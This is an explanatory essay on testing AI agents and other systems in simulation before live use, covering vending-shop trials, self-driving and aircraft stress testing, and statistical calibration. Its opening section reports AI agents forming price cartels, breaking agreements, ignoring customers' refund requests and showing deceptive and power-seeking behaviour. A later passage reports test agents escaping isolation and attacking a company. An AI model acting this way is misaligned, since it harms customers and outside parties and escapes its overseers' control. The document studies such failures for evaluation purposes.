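Nobody can calculate from these trials how much moving from simulation to live use changes profit, because the simulated and live shops used different models and products, ran for different lengths of time, and had different amounts of human help. The simulated scores also leave much room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the newer version, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 an average final balance of $11,182.

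The types of failure are easier to compare. Andon Labs built the original simulation to test business management and coherence over long periods, and both broke down in the live shops. But the original left out much of what an owner has to deal with, such as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs added these problems in Version 2, which draws on the live deployments.

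These additions also don't reproduce the main live failure, in which an agent was too eager to please the person it was dealing with. In recent simulations, agents have made the opposite mistake. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete on a simulated San Francisco street, where they could email one another under pseudonyms. They discussed minimum prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one but soon undercut it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid only $8.54 over six runs. Opus 5 once decided that it could save money by ignoring customers' refund emails because it saw no clear penalty.

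The agents also treated the law differently in the two settings. In the live shop, Claudius and Cash were ready to fix the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In the simulation, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might be illegal but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Teaching agents the law to prevent the live failure would not have prevented the simulated one.

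Differences between models may explain much of this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in the simulation by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but none by Opus 4.8, which also performed worse. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. A test of one version is therefore poor evidence about the next, even when both come from the same developer.

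The instructions differed as well. In the simulation, Opus 4.7 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The first live shop's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were milder and asked Claudius to make profits by stocking popular products. The customers also differed. Real colleagues pleaded, joked and came back the next day, while a simulated customer who never received a refund may have had no way to punish the shop. Evaluation awareness is another possible cause, since an agent that believed the business was a game would have less reason to treat customers fairly. Running one model with the same instructions in both settings would rule out differences in model and instructions as explanations. Penalising the shop for unpaid refunds in the simulation would test whether the difference in customers mattered.

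Even the live shop differed from an ordinary deployment. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler in the first phase, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. Customers at the technology companies tried to trick the agents several times a day, which Andon Labs accepts may have made the trial less realistic. An ordinary office might see fewer absurd discounts, but it might also have nobody watching when they occur. That matters more now that the experiment has grown into AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

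## Searching simulations for failures before deployment

Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers and late deliveries to its simulated shop only after it had run real shops. Most developers would rather discover such problems before a system goes live. They can run the simulation on typical cases and wait for a failure, but a nearly finished system may fail so rarely that this takes millions of runs. Search methods instead steer the simulation towards cases that make the system fail.

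### The steps of a search

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes testing a self-driving car, starting with a written definition of failure and ending with tests on a real track. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then walks on.

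A search needs a definition of failure that a program can check. Fremont and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at 2.5 metres a pedestrian in front is almost touching the car, while one at the side is still about a metre and a half away. A hospital would need an equally specific definition, such as any wait of more than four hours instead of "dangerous delays".

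Next, the tester defines the scenarios. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary words, as with the hesitating pedestrian. An abstract scenario puts that description into a formal language, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value. Fremont and colleagues varied three quantities: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

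Their program drew values at random from these ranges and simulated 1,294 concrete cases, of which 2% were unsafe. Most of the unsafe cases had similar settings, but the rest were scattered, and no simple rule separated safe from unsafe. Seven cases picked at random for the track would have had only about a 13% chance of including at least one unsafe case.

Engineers have to reproduce a failure before fixing it, which can be difficult even in software. When Fremont and colleagues ran identical settings five times, the car took slightly different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Language-model agents vary even more, so the tester may have to rerun a failing case many times and report how often it fails.

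A fix also depends on finding the right cause. The car later behaved unsafely in six runs on the track. Recordings suggested that in four of them Apollo had alternated between giving way to the pedestrian dummy and trying to pass it. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the last, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. Better detection might have prevented that collision but left the other five failures in place.

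After a fix, the tester should rerun the case that failed, try similar cases, and then search again from the beginning. A system that passes the cases its engineers worked on may still fail in others.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose a system passes n independent simulated cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

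p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million live cases. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes about three million such runs. Physical tests are far too slow for this. Fremont's team spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day on about 25 runs.

The formula assumes that the simulated cases are as varied as the live ones and that the simulator classifies each one correctly. It also assumes that the runs are independent, which matters when many agents share a simulation. For a failure of the whole group, such as a run on a bank, one simulation of 1,000 depositors counts as one run, not 1,000.

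*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) warns against treating an absence of observed failures as evidence that none exist. It recommends stress-testing the system instead of repeatedly running it under ordinary conditions.

### Sampling rare conditions more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If the tester draws n scenarios x₁, …, xₙ, the estimated failure rate is

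p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

F(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The probability of the scenario is p(xᵢ) in normal operation and q(xᵢ) in the tester's sample. A scenario that is 500 times as likely in the sample as in normal operation counts 1/500 as much.

For example, suppose two of a hospital's computer systems both go down on one day in 1,000. On 20% of those days the simulated staff lose track of a patient, and on other days they never do. The true failure rate is 0.02%, and 3,000 ordinary runs have about a 55% chance of showing no failure at all. If the tester makes both systems fail in half of the runs, about 300 runs will end in a lost patient. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

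300 × 0.002 / 3,000 = 0.02%,

with a 95% margin of error of about 0.002 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.7 million runs to be as precise.

This precision depends on knowing how often the dangerous condition really occurs. If both systems go down on one day in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. The sample must also give every possible cause of failure some chance of appearing.

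Long simulations add another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 50 steps has a weight of 0.8, the run has a weight of about 0.000014. A few runs with much larger weights can then dominate the estimate and make it unreliable. This happens after fewer steps when there are many agents, each making random choices.

### Adaptive stress testing in aviation

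Testers often don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm acts as an opponent and finds them by trial and error. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which aviation authorities call a near mid-air collision.

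At each step, the opponent chooses a disturbance. In the aircraft tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, apart from the climbs and descents that ACAS X ordered. The opponent looks for the most likely route to a failure:

maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, and p is how likely that disturbance is in normal flight. Without this term, the search would return useless results, because almost any system fails in strange enough conditions; for example, no self-driving car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment.

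The opponent learns from a reward with three parts:

- At every step it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is higher for more likely disturbances. Adding these logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed.

The penalty for distance shrinks as the opponent gets closer to a failure, so the opponent gets feedback on its progress before it has found one. If the bonus and penalty are large enough, the opponent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely way to cause it.

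Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a finished program and could not see its internal state. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator also had too many parts for the opponent to control directly. The opponent therefore chose only the seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so engineers can replay any failure. The search algorithm returned more often to sequences that had scored well, but kept trying new ones.

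The researchers searched 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near-collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Given the same computing time, random sampling found none in the two-aircraft test.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the opponent was trying to cause failures and the starting positions already made them likely. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.036% of a separate set of 75 million simulated encounters. The other 82 starting positions may still be unsafe, because the search could have missed a failure.

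Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two versions of a system, which is useful after a fix. The opponent runs both versions with the same seeds and earns its reward when one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 where ACAS X had a near-collision but TCAS, the older system, did not, and 22 where only TCAS had one. ACAS X was safer overall but had introduced new failures. ACAS X waits longer before giving an instruction, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

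### Language models as testers

When an AI agent talks to customers or colleagues, a disturbance may be a sentence, and there are too many possible sentences to list. A language model can act as the opponent. It writes a scenario, plays the other people in it, reads the agent's replies, and changes its approach when the agent behaves well. Another model then checks the transcripts for failures.

Searching simulations finds failures that no one thought to list, but the number it finds is not a failure rate. Estimating a rate with importance sampling requires the probability of each scenario in normal use, which is unknown for an invented conversation. The scenarios may also be unrealistic enough to trigger evaluation awareness in the agent.

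The model that checks the transcripts also makes mistakes, and its mistakes matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a failure. If the checker catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, it will flag about 109 transcripts, of which only 9 or 10 contain a failure. Reid and colleagues advise comparing the checker with human readers on a representative sample and repeating the comparison whenever the task, the agents' models or the checker changes.

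People can also read records of agents' behavior to find failures for the automated tester to look for. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three models working with files and databases. The models acted without checking what was there, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, let irrelevant data distract them, and made malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops during demanding tasks. These models are now old, but it is easy to test new ones for the same failures. For example, a tester could ask an agent to refund a customer who does not exist and see whether it refunds someone with a similar name.

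### Failures that appear only between agents

Lee and colleagues found a type of failure that tests with two aircraft could not have revealed. When two aircraft meet, their ACAS X systems exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each pair exchanges messages separately, so one aircraft may receive conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others fly around it. In the failures the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ACAS X told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

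Reid and colleagues describe six kinds of failure that can arise between language-model agents, even when one organisation controls all the agents. They invented the examples in the table because companies have published little about real cases.

| Failure | Example | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K as 105K, and the purchasing, production and transport agents all act on it | Insert the error deliberately and measure the cost at each later stage |
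| Communication failure | An agent running a power grid calls a fragile substation "stable", and another agent announces that power is back to normal | Vary the wording and length of messages, and count how often the receiver asks for clarification |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss a new kind of fraud | Give each agent the same new cases separately and compare their errors |
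| Conformity bias | A panel of planning agents adopts the first confident proposal | Compare each agent's answer alone with its answer after it sees a wrong majority |
| Deficient theory of mind (poor understanding of what others know or will do) | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% | Have each agent predict what the others will do, then compare the predictions with their actions |
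| Mixed motives | An agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases because another requires approval above $10,000 | Simulate several months and track the company's profit as well as each agent's own target |

Monoculture collapse can make a system look much safer than it is. If five agents each miss 10% of frauds independently, only one fraud in 100,000 will get past all five. If they share blind spots, as many as one in ten may. Using models from different developers helps, but those models may have learned from much of the same text.

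Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can both produce a unanimous wrong answer, but they need different remedies. If the agents give the same wrong answer when tested separately, the organisation needs more varied agents. If they answer correctly when tested separately but wrongly as a group, the organisation should change how they discuss the question, for example by collecting every answer before any agent sees the others'.

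Inserting an error deliberately shows how far it spreads, but not how often such errors will arise. Suppose the forecasting agent misreads one chart in 500, and 60% of those errors get past every later agent. The group then fails on 0.12% of charts. Testing the forecasting agent alone would reveal only its error rate of 1 in 500, while testing the group on typical charts would take thousands of runs to produce a few failures.

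The agents in these tests should have the same models, instructions and tools as the agents the organisation will deploy. Reid and colleagues point out that changing a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They also suggest that the people looking for failures should work independently of the development team, which has a deadline to meet.

The environment that contains the test can also fail. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an OpenAI security test that failed to isolate its agents. The agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hundreds of them took part in the attack together, which a single-agent test could not have shown.

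### What a simulated failure or pass is worth

Fremont and colleagues chose seven of their simulated cases and ran them on a test track in California, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. They ran most cases several times.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
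| Safe, with other safe cases around it | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, unsafe behaviour was about nine times as common in cases that had failed in simulation (62.5% of runs) as in those that had passed (6.7%), so the search was a good way to choose track tests. But the 6.7% comes from one unsafe run in 15. Even if the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%, and repeated runs of the same case may not be independent. The team also chose cases close to failure, so the 6.7% does not estimate the rate for all cases that passed in simulation.

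In the one false clearance, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The simulated distance looked safe, since it was larger than the 5.45 metres in one of the cases that the researchers considered robustly safe, but there were unsafe cases with similar settings. A tester choosing which simulated passes to check in reality should therefore consider both the score and how the result changes when the settings change slightly.

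Some of the difference came from the track equipment. An operator had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so its timing varied. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with their actual timings, but the simulated car still followed a noticeably different path and turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to guarantee the car's safety.

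The value of a pass also depends on what the tester wants to know. Zhan and colleagues made four different checks on the real equipment for the 240 light-switching trials that had passed in their smart-home simulator.

| What they checked on the real equipment | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The light's status when the command reported completion | 240 |
| The light's reported status at the chosen checking time | 20 |
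| What the camera saw at that time | 42 |
| The final result, after the light had time to settle | 0 |

In these trials, a pass in simulation always predicted the final result correctly, but it gave no evidence that the status was correct when the command reported completion. The brief failures recorded by the camera happened while the system was switching lights off.

The second simulator never disagreed with the first, but it updated only every tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate checks made after 0.05 seconds. On a set of 160 trials, the first simulator's false-clearance rate was 18.75%. Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators reduced the rate to 17.5%, but only because the second could not evaluate a quarter of the trials.

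Real measurements were more useful. Zhan and colleagues used their earlier trials to estimate how often each kind of check failed, then predicted failures for a door sensor that switches on a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured physically. In all 11 sessions, these predictions were more accurate than those of a simpler method that ignored the kind of check. In the later sessions, where the researchers controlled the lighting, predictions from a detailed table of each device's past results were usually even more accurate.

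Failures can also depend on the equipment. The researchers repeated the audit in an office and a second home, and found no false clearances in 200 trials. Both sites had devices that reported a change only after confirming it, which prevented some of the errors seen in the first home. But the cameras there could not time very brief failures, so the researchers drew no conclusions about them.

### Why failures and clean searches are not equal evidence

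A simulated failure matters only if its cause can also occur in reality, and engineers can often check this. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found happened because a pilot suddenly climbed or descended towards another aircraft. Real pilots would do this even less often than the simulation assumed, because ACAS X warns them about nearby traffic before it gives an instruction, and the simulator left those warnings out. Fixing every simulated failure can make the real system worse. The developers could have prevented these near-collisions by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but pilots would then have received more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights.

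A search that finds no failures is harder to check, because the simulation may leave out a cause of failure that nobody thought to model. In the aircraft simulation, the sensors had no random errors and pilots always followed an instruction after a fixed delay, so no search could have found a failure caused by a noisy range measurement or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. Mathematical verification can prove that a model contains no failures, which a search cannot, but it has the same limitation, and Lee and colleagues note that it often requires a simplified model. Multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the simulator's errors does not help if that rate is zero.

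Reid and colleagues therefore recommend moving from simulation to a realistic but isolated test, then to a small live trial with extra supervision, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. An unexpected result at any stage is a reason to stop and investigate. The live trial can expose causes of failure the simulation left out, but the extra supervision may hide coordination problems, because people step in before one agent's mistake reaches the next.

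## Correcting simulated results with real data

Modellers can also use measurements from live trials to adjust the simulator until its output matches what happened, or to correct its results afterwards without changing the simulator.

### How calibration works

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches real observations. The modeller first lists the parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as how readily nurses override the software, and gives each a plausible range. The next step is to choose targets, such as last year's bed occupancy and waiting times, and a measure of how far the simulation is from them. A common choice is

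D(θ) = Σ ((simulated valueₖ − observed valueₖ) / σₖ)²,

where θ is a set of parameter values and σₖ is the uncertainty in target k. A computer then tries thousands of sets and keeps those with a small D.

*Empirical calibration of a simulation model of opioid use disorder* applies this approach to people with opioid addiction in Massachusetts. The researchers used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws a value from every slice. They kept all the acceptable parameter sets instead of only the best one, so that the forecasts would reflect the remaining uncertainty. The model fitted its targets well, including some set aside for checking, but the data could not determine several parameters, including those describing what happens to people after treatment. A state would need those parameters to compare aftercare programmes.

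### Why several good fits can forecast differently

Statisticians call parameters non-identifiable when two or more sets of values match the data equally well. *Incorporating Additional Evidence as Prior Information to Resolve Non‐Identifiability*, a tutorial on disease models, notes for example that an illness people catch and recover from quickly can produce the same number of cases as one they catch and recover from slowly.

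Suppose that 20% of a population is ill at any time. If a fraction a of healthy people fall ill each year and a fraction b of ill people recover, the number of cases is steady when the proportion ill is a/(a + b). Rates of 10% and 40% give 20%, and so do rates of 2% and 8%. Now suppose a new treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. With the first pair of rates, the model forecasts that illness will eventually fall to 10/(10 + 50), or 16.7%. With the second, it forecasts 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. Following individual patients to see how long they stay ill would help to choose between the two pairs, whereas more years of the same data would not, because both pairs produce a steady 20%.

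Parameter values that fit the same data can differ greatly. In a model of a plant epidemic, *Practical Identifiability of Plant Growth Models* compares two parameter sets in which one parameter differs by a factor of 24 and another by a factor of 1.7. Both sets fit the data, and their infection curves are almost indistinguishable.

Modellers need to hold some data back when fitting a model, because a model that fits past data can still forecast badly. *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies* generated 30 years of artificial data on precancerous cervical lesions from a model with known parameters, added random noise, and then fitted the same model to the first 20 years. Although the model's structure was exactly right, many sets of parameter values fitted those 20 years, and one of them forecast the last ten badly.

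The held-back data should resemble the intended use. If a model is meant for new hospitals, the modeller should test it on a hospital whose data were not used in the fitting, rather than on a random tenth of the records from the old ones. The modeller must also use the held-back data only once, because choosing the parameter set that does best on them turns them into calibration data. If all the data come from before a change of rules, Lucas's objection still applies.

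A modeller can check for non-identifiability before using real data, by generating artificial data with known parameter values and testing whether calibration recovers them. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* does this for a model of a cell's electrical activity, and the recovered values are very close to the true ones. But the test can't detect a model with the wrong structure, because the same model generates the data and is fitted to it.

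### Training across many versions of the simulator

Calibration often leaves a range of plausible values, and a policy trained for one of them may fail under the others. In domain randomisation, the modeller draws new values for each training run, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the best average score:

maximise E_θ[score of π in simulator θ].

In a simulation of bed-assignment software, nurses might respond within two minutes and ignore 5% of its advice in one run, then take 15 minutes and ignore 40% in the next. A policy that exploits a quirk of one run will do badly in the others.

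Training for the highest average score can still favour a fragile policy. Suppose 10% of the versions are difficult, and one policy scores 95 in ordinary versions and 40 in difficult ones, for an average of 89.5. Another scores 85 in every version. Training will favour the first policy, which would score only 40 if the real ward were difficult. Giving difficult versions enough weight would favour the second policy instead, but it would score 10 points lower on an ordinary ward.

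Domain randomisation varies only the parameters the modeller has chosen, and widening their ranges does not add a cause that the model lacks. Drawing values separately for each simulated nurse also makes it very unlikely that every nurse on a shift will ignore the software, as might happen on a real shift.

The same difficulty arises when the other agents are programs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of learned control for mobile networks, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that independently developed control programs may conflict when they act on the same network. An operator could randomise phone traffic in training and still be unprepared for another company's program. Lu and colleagues say a policy trained in simulation also needs monitoring in live use and a way to return to the previous version.

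### Tuning a simulator to rank systems correctly

An institution choosing between systems may only need to rank them correctly. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed judging and tuning a simulator by how well its scores predict which system will do better in reality. They tested nine navigation models for a small wheeled robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three ways, scanned each layout in 3D, and ran every model over the same routes in the laboratory and in Habitat, the simulator for a 2019 competition. They did 405 runs in each setting, and the real ones took about 40 hours.

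They then calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones, which is 1 if the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For success rates it was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, and the models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

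Kadian and colleagues switched sliding on and off and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, without retraining the models. They kept the combination with the highest correlation.

| | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by route length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order (by route-weighted score) | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

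The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. Real robots move imprecisely, so the more predictive simulator was less realistic in this respect. The researchers suspect that the movement errors they simulated did not match the real robot's.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and calculated the final correlations with the same nine models in the same room, without reserving any data for testing. Even without that problem, a correlation of 0.844 from nine models is compatible with a true value from about 0.41 to 0.97.

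Later robot studies support the general idea. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the correlation between simulated and real results on four tasks was −0.475 with a standard set of simulations and 0.895 with simulations that mirrored the real test conditions. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those of 752 real trials in which robots picked up objects. Opening and closing tasks had fewer real trials, and their correlations were positive but less certain.

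A simulator's scores can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real results. If it overestimated every system by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1. The method also needs real results for several systems, and a central bank will rarely have tried nine payment rules on real banks.

### The paired correction

An institution with only one system to evaluate can run some of the same cases in simulation and in reality, and use the difference to correct the simulated average. Let S be the simulated result of a case and R the real one, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The real success rate is the average of R, and

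E[R] = E[S] + E[R − S].

This is true however bad the simulator is. The modeller can estimate E[S] from a large number N of cheap simulated cases and E[R − S] from a small number n of paired trials:

estimate = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ).

The last term is an estimate of the transfer gap with its sign reversed, so the formula subtracts the gap from the simulated score. Errors in the simulator don't bias the estimate, because they appear in both terms and cancel on average. They do affect its standard error:

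SE = √(Var(R − S)/n + Var(S)/N).

More simulation shrinks only Var(S)/N. The rest depends on how consistently the simulator agrees with reality and on the number of paired trials.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions, and extends it to medians and regression coefficients. The paper traces the version for averages to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator.

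Suppose two hospitals each have a simulator that reports 90% success over 10,000 cases, and each runs 100 paired trials.

| | Less accurate simulator | More accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation, succeeded in reality | 68 | 85 |
| Passed in simulation, failed in reality | 20 | 5 |
| Failed in simulation, succeeded in reality | 2 | 0 |
| Failed in both | 10 | 10 |
| Real successes | 70 | 85 |
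| Corrected estimate | 72% | 85% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 4.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error from the real trials alone | 4.6 points | 3.6 points |

With the less accurate simulator, R − S is −1 in 20 trials, +1 in 2 and 0 in the other 78. Its average is −0.18, so the estimate is 90% − 18% = 72%. Its variance is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.1876, which gives

SE = √(0.1876/100 + 0.09/10,000) = 0.043.

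The estimate is about as precise as one from 110 real trials, so the 10,000 simulated cases added very little. The estimate is higher than the 70% from the real trials because 88 of the paired cases passed in simulation, compared with 90% of cases overall, which suggests that the paired cases were slightly harder than usual.

With the more accurate simulator, the average of R − S is −0.05 and its variance is 0.0475, so the standard error is 2.2 points. A hospital would need about 260 real trials to get the same precision without the simulator. Both simulators gave the same 90% result, and nothing in the 10,000 cases would have shown which was more accurate.

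An inaccurate simulator can make the corrected estimate worse than the real trials alone, because Var(R − S) may be larger than Var(R). Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a version that prevents this when there are enough data:

estimate = (real average) + λ × (simulated average over all cases − simulated average over the paired cases).

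When λ is 1, this is the formula above, and when λ is 0, it doesn't use the simulator. The modeller chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. For the less accurate simulator this is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error from 4.3 points to 4.1. If there are many more simulated cases than real ones, using the best λ with n real trials gives the same standard error as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials would without the simulator, where ρ is the correlation between R and S. So 100 real trials are equivalent to 133 if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 526 if it is 0.9.

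### What the correction saves in practice

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the paired correction to a robot arm that picks up objects. They tested one policy on 60 real objects and on digital copies of them, then on up to 700 more simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the correction reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. In a test of another policy, they repeated simulated cases until they had 50,000, but the uncertainty levelled off within the first 5,000.

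The benefit for that policy also depended heavily on the choice of cases. With objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the correction saved over 20% of the trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the correction saved no trials. The simulated results reflected the difference between the hard position and the easy ones but did not predict the small differences among the easy ones.

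Badithela and colleagues also improved the pairs without more real trials. They ran each simulated case from 20 slightly different starting points and averaged the results, which reduced random noise. Modellers could do the same with language-model agents, whose behaviour varies between runs.

The gains so far are smaller for simulated people. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 from a language model. The result was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. By the formula for averages, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the model's decisions and the human ones. In another study, of two large social surveys with 100 human responses each, the gain was up to 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but people answer the same question differently on different days,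 which limits how well any model can predict them.

Many researchers skip the correction. After showing that a language model matches people in some experiments, they treat its answers to new questions as if people had given them. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. In a comparison they cite, covering 156 published studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

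Even accurate predictions can misstate differences between groups. Suppose a model overestimates donations by £5 for one group of customers and underestimates them by £5 for another of the same size. Its average error is zero, but it misjudges the difference between the groups by £10. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, predictions that were right 90% of the time produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

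A simpler statistical model may also do as well as a language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models with human survey respondents. The best language model scored 0.81 on the paper's overall measure, while a statistical model fitted to other people's answers scored 0.82 and was cheaper to run. The same people's real answers scored 0.89. According to the paper, language models are acceptable for predicting the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but researchers should use the statistical model to decide how many people to recruit.

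Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers still need the simulation once they have enough human data to estimate its bias reliably. For a cheap survey, they may not. The correction is more useful where each real trial is expensive, as in a hospital, but these results come from individuals answering separately. To correct a simulated market or ward, the modeller must pair simulated groups with real ones, which are much harder to recruit than individuals.

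### Why a thousand interactions are not a thousand trials

The standard errors above assume that the paired trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as the simulation. Suppose a company tests its software in 1,000 interactions at one hospital and wants to know how it will perform at others. All 1,000 share the same staff, computer systems and habits. If c is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals, then m interactions at one hospital are worth

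m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With c at 0.05, the 1,000 interactions are worth about 20, and a million would be worth no more. A hundred interactions at each of ten hospitals would be worth about 168. The company also can't estimate c from a single hospital, so it would not know how much it was overstating its evidence.

A hospital interested only in its own wards can ignore differences between hospitals, but its trials from the same shift may still be correlated. If the 100 trials with the more accurate simulator came from five shifts of 20 trials each, and differences between shifts accounted for 10% of the variation in R − S, the standard error would be 3.7 points instead of 2.2. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues kept trials from the same session together when they separated calibration data from held-back data, and they warn that "repeated trials on one deployment are not independent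 deployments".

Paired trials can also be unrepresentative. If the simulator overestimates success by 5 points on weekdays and 15 at weekends, the average over a whole week is about 7.9 points. A hospital that ran 90 of its 100 trials on weekdays would estimate only 6. It can correct this by weighting the trials to match the real week, if it ran enough weekend trials. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that the trials never included, such as a new rule that changes how staff behave.

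### Safety factors

An institution with few real trials may apply a safety factor, such as doubling the simulated failure rate before comparing it with the limit. Both simulators in the example gave a failure rate of 10%, so doubling it produces 20%. That is enough for the hospital with the more accurate simulator, where the corrected estimate is 15%, but too low for the other hospital, where it is 28%. A factor needs support from earlier comparisons between the same kind of simulation and reality. In OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, but the largest was a factor of 21.

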